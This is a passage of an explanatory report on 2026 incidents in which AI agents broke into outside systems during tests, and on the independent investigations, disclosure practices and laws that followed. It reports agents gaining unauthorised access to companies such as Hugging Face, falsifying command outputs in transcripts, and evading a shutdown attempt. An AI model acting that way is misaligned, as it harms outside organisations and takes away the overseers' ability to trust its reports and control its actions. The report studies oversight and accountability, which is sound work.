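Most of the public evidence about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests, which usually decided what to look for and what to publish. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they saw OpenAI's own records, which outsiders rarely can. They needed OpenAI's agreement, and people disagree about whether the investigation was independent.

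### What OpenAI agreed to

METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on July 29. It covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym, which could have let it blame the benchmark. But METR's answer also mentions two conditions OpenAI had chosen, the tens of thousands of agents running at once and the budgets that let some of them run for days.

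The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how good OpenAI's own investigation was or whether its planned fixes would help.

METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth in six days. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

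The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. It supplied the larger set of transcripts only on the third visit. In those transcripts, METR discovered that agents had falsified some of their command outputs, which it would have missed if the investigation had ended on schedule.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal research model, and details of how often the agents' containers had reset. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

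### Was the investigation independent?

METR says the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Critics object that OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time, which gave the investigators a reason not to upset the company. Some want an equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate plane crashes without an airline's permission.

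METR's findings are good evidence that OpenAI didn't dictate the conclusions. METR disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, and it published its evidence of false outputs in the transcripts. METR (2026) announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it does need developers to give it access.

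The critics have a stronger case about what METR could see. Readers can learn from a statement about redactions whether METR had to leave out something important that it knew, but not whether there was evidence that OpenAI never provided. OpenAI set the dates, and its staff assembled the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noticed no redactions in the transcripts, but it had to rely on OpenAI's word that there were none.

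The biggest gap is probably the lack of access to the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model after the incident, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. According to a reporter's notes in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the deactivation was permanent. Withdrawing the model was a reasonable precaution, but it also prevented investigators from replaying the incident. In Anthropic's case, replays helped overturn the company's first explanation of its own incidents. If OpenAI still has the encrypted copy, it could let investigators run it in a sealed environment.

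Outsiders have since examined one of the subjects that the agreement left out: in October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of independent review can vary. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

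METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is much better than omitting evidence silently. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, though, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

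### METR's proposal for finding the cause

METR published its own plan for such investigations on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes the plan, companies would keep systematic records of cases in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. The most serious cases would get a deeper investigation, led or at least thoroughly reviewed by independent researchers.

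The investigators would first establish what happened and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

This requires much more access than OpenAI gave. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which covers the four incidents in Irregular's tests, comes closer:

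| What METR asks for | What OpenAI granted | What Anthropic has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Under discussion in July, but not mentioned in September |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7–13 | Transcripts, including some from outside the incident periods |
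| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Employees, who may share confidential information |
| Searches of training data | None, since training was out of scope | Not mentioned |

In July Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR could run the relevant models. When Anthropic described the signed agreement in September, it called the access "wide-ranging" and gave only examples of what it covered, so the agreement may also include the models and the training data. Assembling material for METR also led Anthropic to the transcripts containing its fourth incident.

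*If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a good case for independent investigation. A harmful action alone doesn't establish that a model is misaligned, because the action may have a benign explanation, and researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found one. In Anthropic's incidents, however, the company's later explanation was worse than its first. First impressions can be wrong in either direction, so neither the developer's nor its critics' should settle the matter.

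For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining a model without parts of its training data to see how those parts influenced the behaviour. This would probably be expensive, but it would provide better evidence of a cause than reading old transcripts. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation did this well, but it was not designed to find the cause.

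Wider access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. An investigator that could run unreleased models and search training data would be a much more attractive target. That is a good reason to keep the most sensitive work on the developer's premises.

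### How each case became public

METR's proposal depends on companies recording and reporting their incidents, and so far they have done this very differently:

| Case | When the organisation knew | When the public learned of it | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face had already published the breach |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic searched its old runs |
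| AISI's test | July 28 | August 4 | AISI's own security alert |
| Meta | Not public | August 5 | A news report |
| Google | End of July | September 18 | Questions from a newspaper |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | By August 12 | Later in September | An announcement by Australia's prime minister |

OpenAI was the quickest to disclose in one case and among the slowest in another. Its one-day response time in July understates the delay, because it is measured from when OpenAI recognised that its agents were responsible, a week after the attack had ended.

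Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, gives OpenAI some credit for its July admission, but less than if nobody had known about the breach. He argues that OpenAI could have stayed silent, since Hugging Face hadn't identified it as the attacker. Staying silent looks less realistic now, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the address of OpenAI's package repository. Saunders also quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." The claim comes from one anonymous source, but it fits the warnings from May and June that OpenAI later described.

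The first disclosure left out a lot. As of July 23, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. That day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" and published it on August 26, 36 days after its admission. The report was 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page report the same day (Fortune). OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

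Anthropic searched for incidents that none of the organisations it reached had noticed. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account three days later. Because it moved quickly, it missed the fourth incident and later had to withdraw part of its explanation. Publishing early and correcting the account afterwards still seems better than publishing a polished one months later, especially when other developers use the same testing company and could check their own runs.

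Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had found out. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, credits The Information with breaking the Meta story. He also quotes The Wall Street Journal, which reported that Google thought the break-ins didn't warrant public disclosure, because Gemini had done the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it identified the company as real.

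Both reasons are weak. Causing no harm doesn't make the access authorised, and a model that stops once may not stop reliably. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it recognised a real company, but it rarely stopped again in replays. Google's decision not to publish also kept potentially good news from other testers.

### What a common threshold would have to settle

A shared rule would first have to define an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines one as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. Google and AISI both had little to report under that definition, AISI because its agents' attack on a stranger's project failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that aviation and healthcare also collect reports of near-misses, because these help investigators find causes and patterns. For AI agents, unauthorised access to an outsider's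 system, or a serious attempt at it, would be a better trigger for reporting than proven harm.

The rule also needs deadlines. Suppose a developer had to tell the affected organisation within three days of discovering a break-in and publish an account within 30. Anthropic would have met both deadlines for its first three incidents, except with the organisation it couldn't reach. Google would have missed the publication deadline by about three weeks. OpenAI would have met both for Hugging Face, but it took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

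A disclosure deadline that runs from discovery never starts for a company that never searches its logs. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A useful rule would require developers to monitor or regularly search the runs in which an agent could get online. It would also have to cover training, because otherwise it wouldn't apply if OpenAI's agents broke into a government portal during a training run.

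Developers would also need to report the same basic facts: the model, its instructions, what it reached, how the developer found out and how many runs the developer searched. Without the number of runs, nobody can estimate how often break-ins happen. The affected organisations may not want publicity, but a regulator could receive their names in confidence and so avoid counting the same victim twice.

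### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on July 23. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill names the attack as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

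The bill would also require developers to report events involving at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or a loss of control. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is deliberately provoking or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face, so the bill would probably not require OpenAI to report that attack, even though the sponsors cite it. The draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which may explain why the exclusion covers it.

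Some exclusion is reasonable, because tests such as Anthropic's Siren deliberately tempt models to misbehave. If developers had to report every case, they would send the regulator more reports than it could handle and might test less. The bill could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test and drop it when an agent reaches somebody else's system. Even with that change, most of the 2026 cases would fall below the high thresholds for deaths and damage, so they would count only if officials treated them as a loss of control or as a model hiding its actions.

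The shutdown requirement fits the events of July better. OpenAI was slow to stop its ExploitGym runs on July 19, and it missed one model when it tried to shut down the internal research model's whole family. A legal duty to be able to stop a model might have forced the company to fix these problems earlier. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know the agents had escaped and so had no reason to order a shutdown.

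If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on September 30 about the attack and the wider pattern of agent incidents (METR). Altman has told reporters that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense" and that he is open to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot" (Mowshowitz). An audit law could give investigators the access that METR had to negotiate.

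### Europe and the Paris Call

According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026), the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market since August 2, 2026. The Commission can also fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

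Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never meant to release, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The act does cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial better than a sandbox that somebody left connected by mistake. The companies may also point out that the attack on Hugging Face and most of the other known break-ins happened before August 2.

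If the exemption does cover these tests, European law has a large gap. Developers turn off their misuse filters for pre-release tests, so an agent can be more dangerous to outsiders during them than after it goes on sale.

The reported plan names only the two companies that have published the most about their incidents. This may reflect how serious their cases were, but Google's and Meta's models also broke into other companies' systems. If only companies that disclose incidents are investigated, developers will have less reason to search their records. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating early disclosure as a reason to lower a fine and concealment as a reason to raise it.

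The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is voluntary. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9 along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The call sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, so each company can decide how soon to send an alert.
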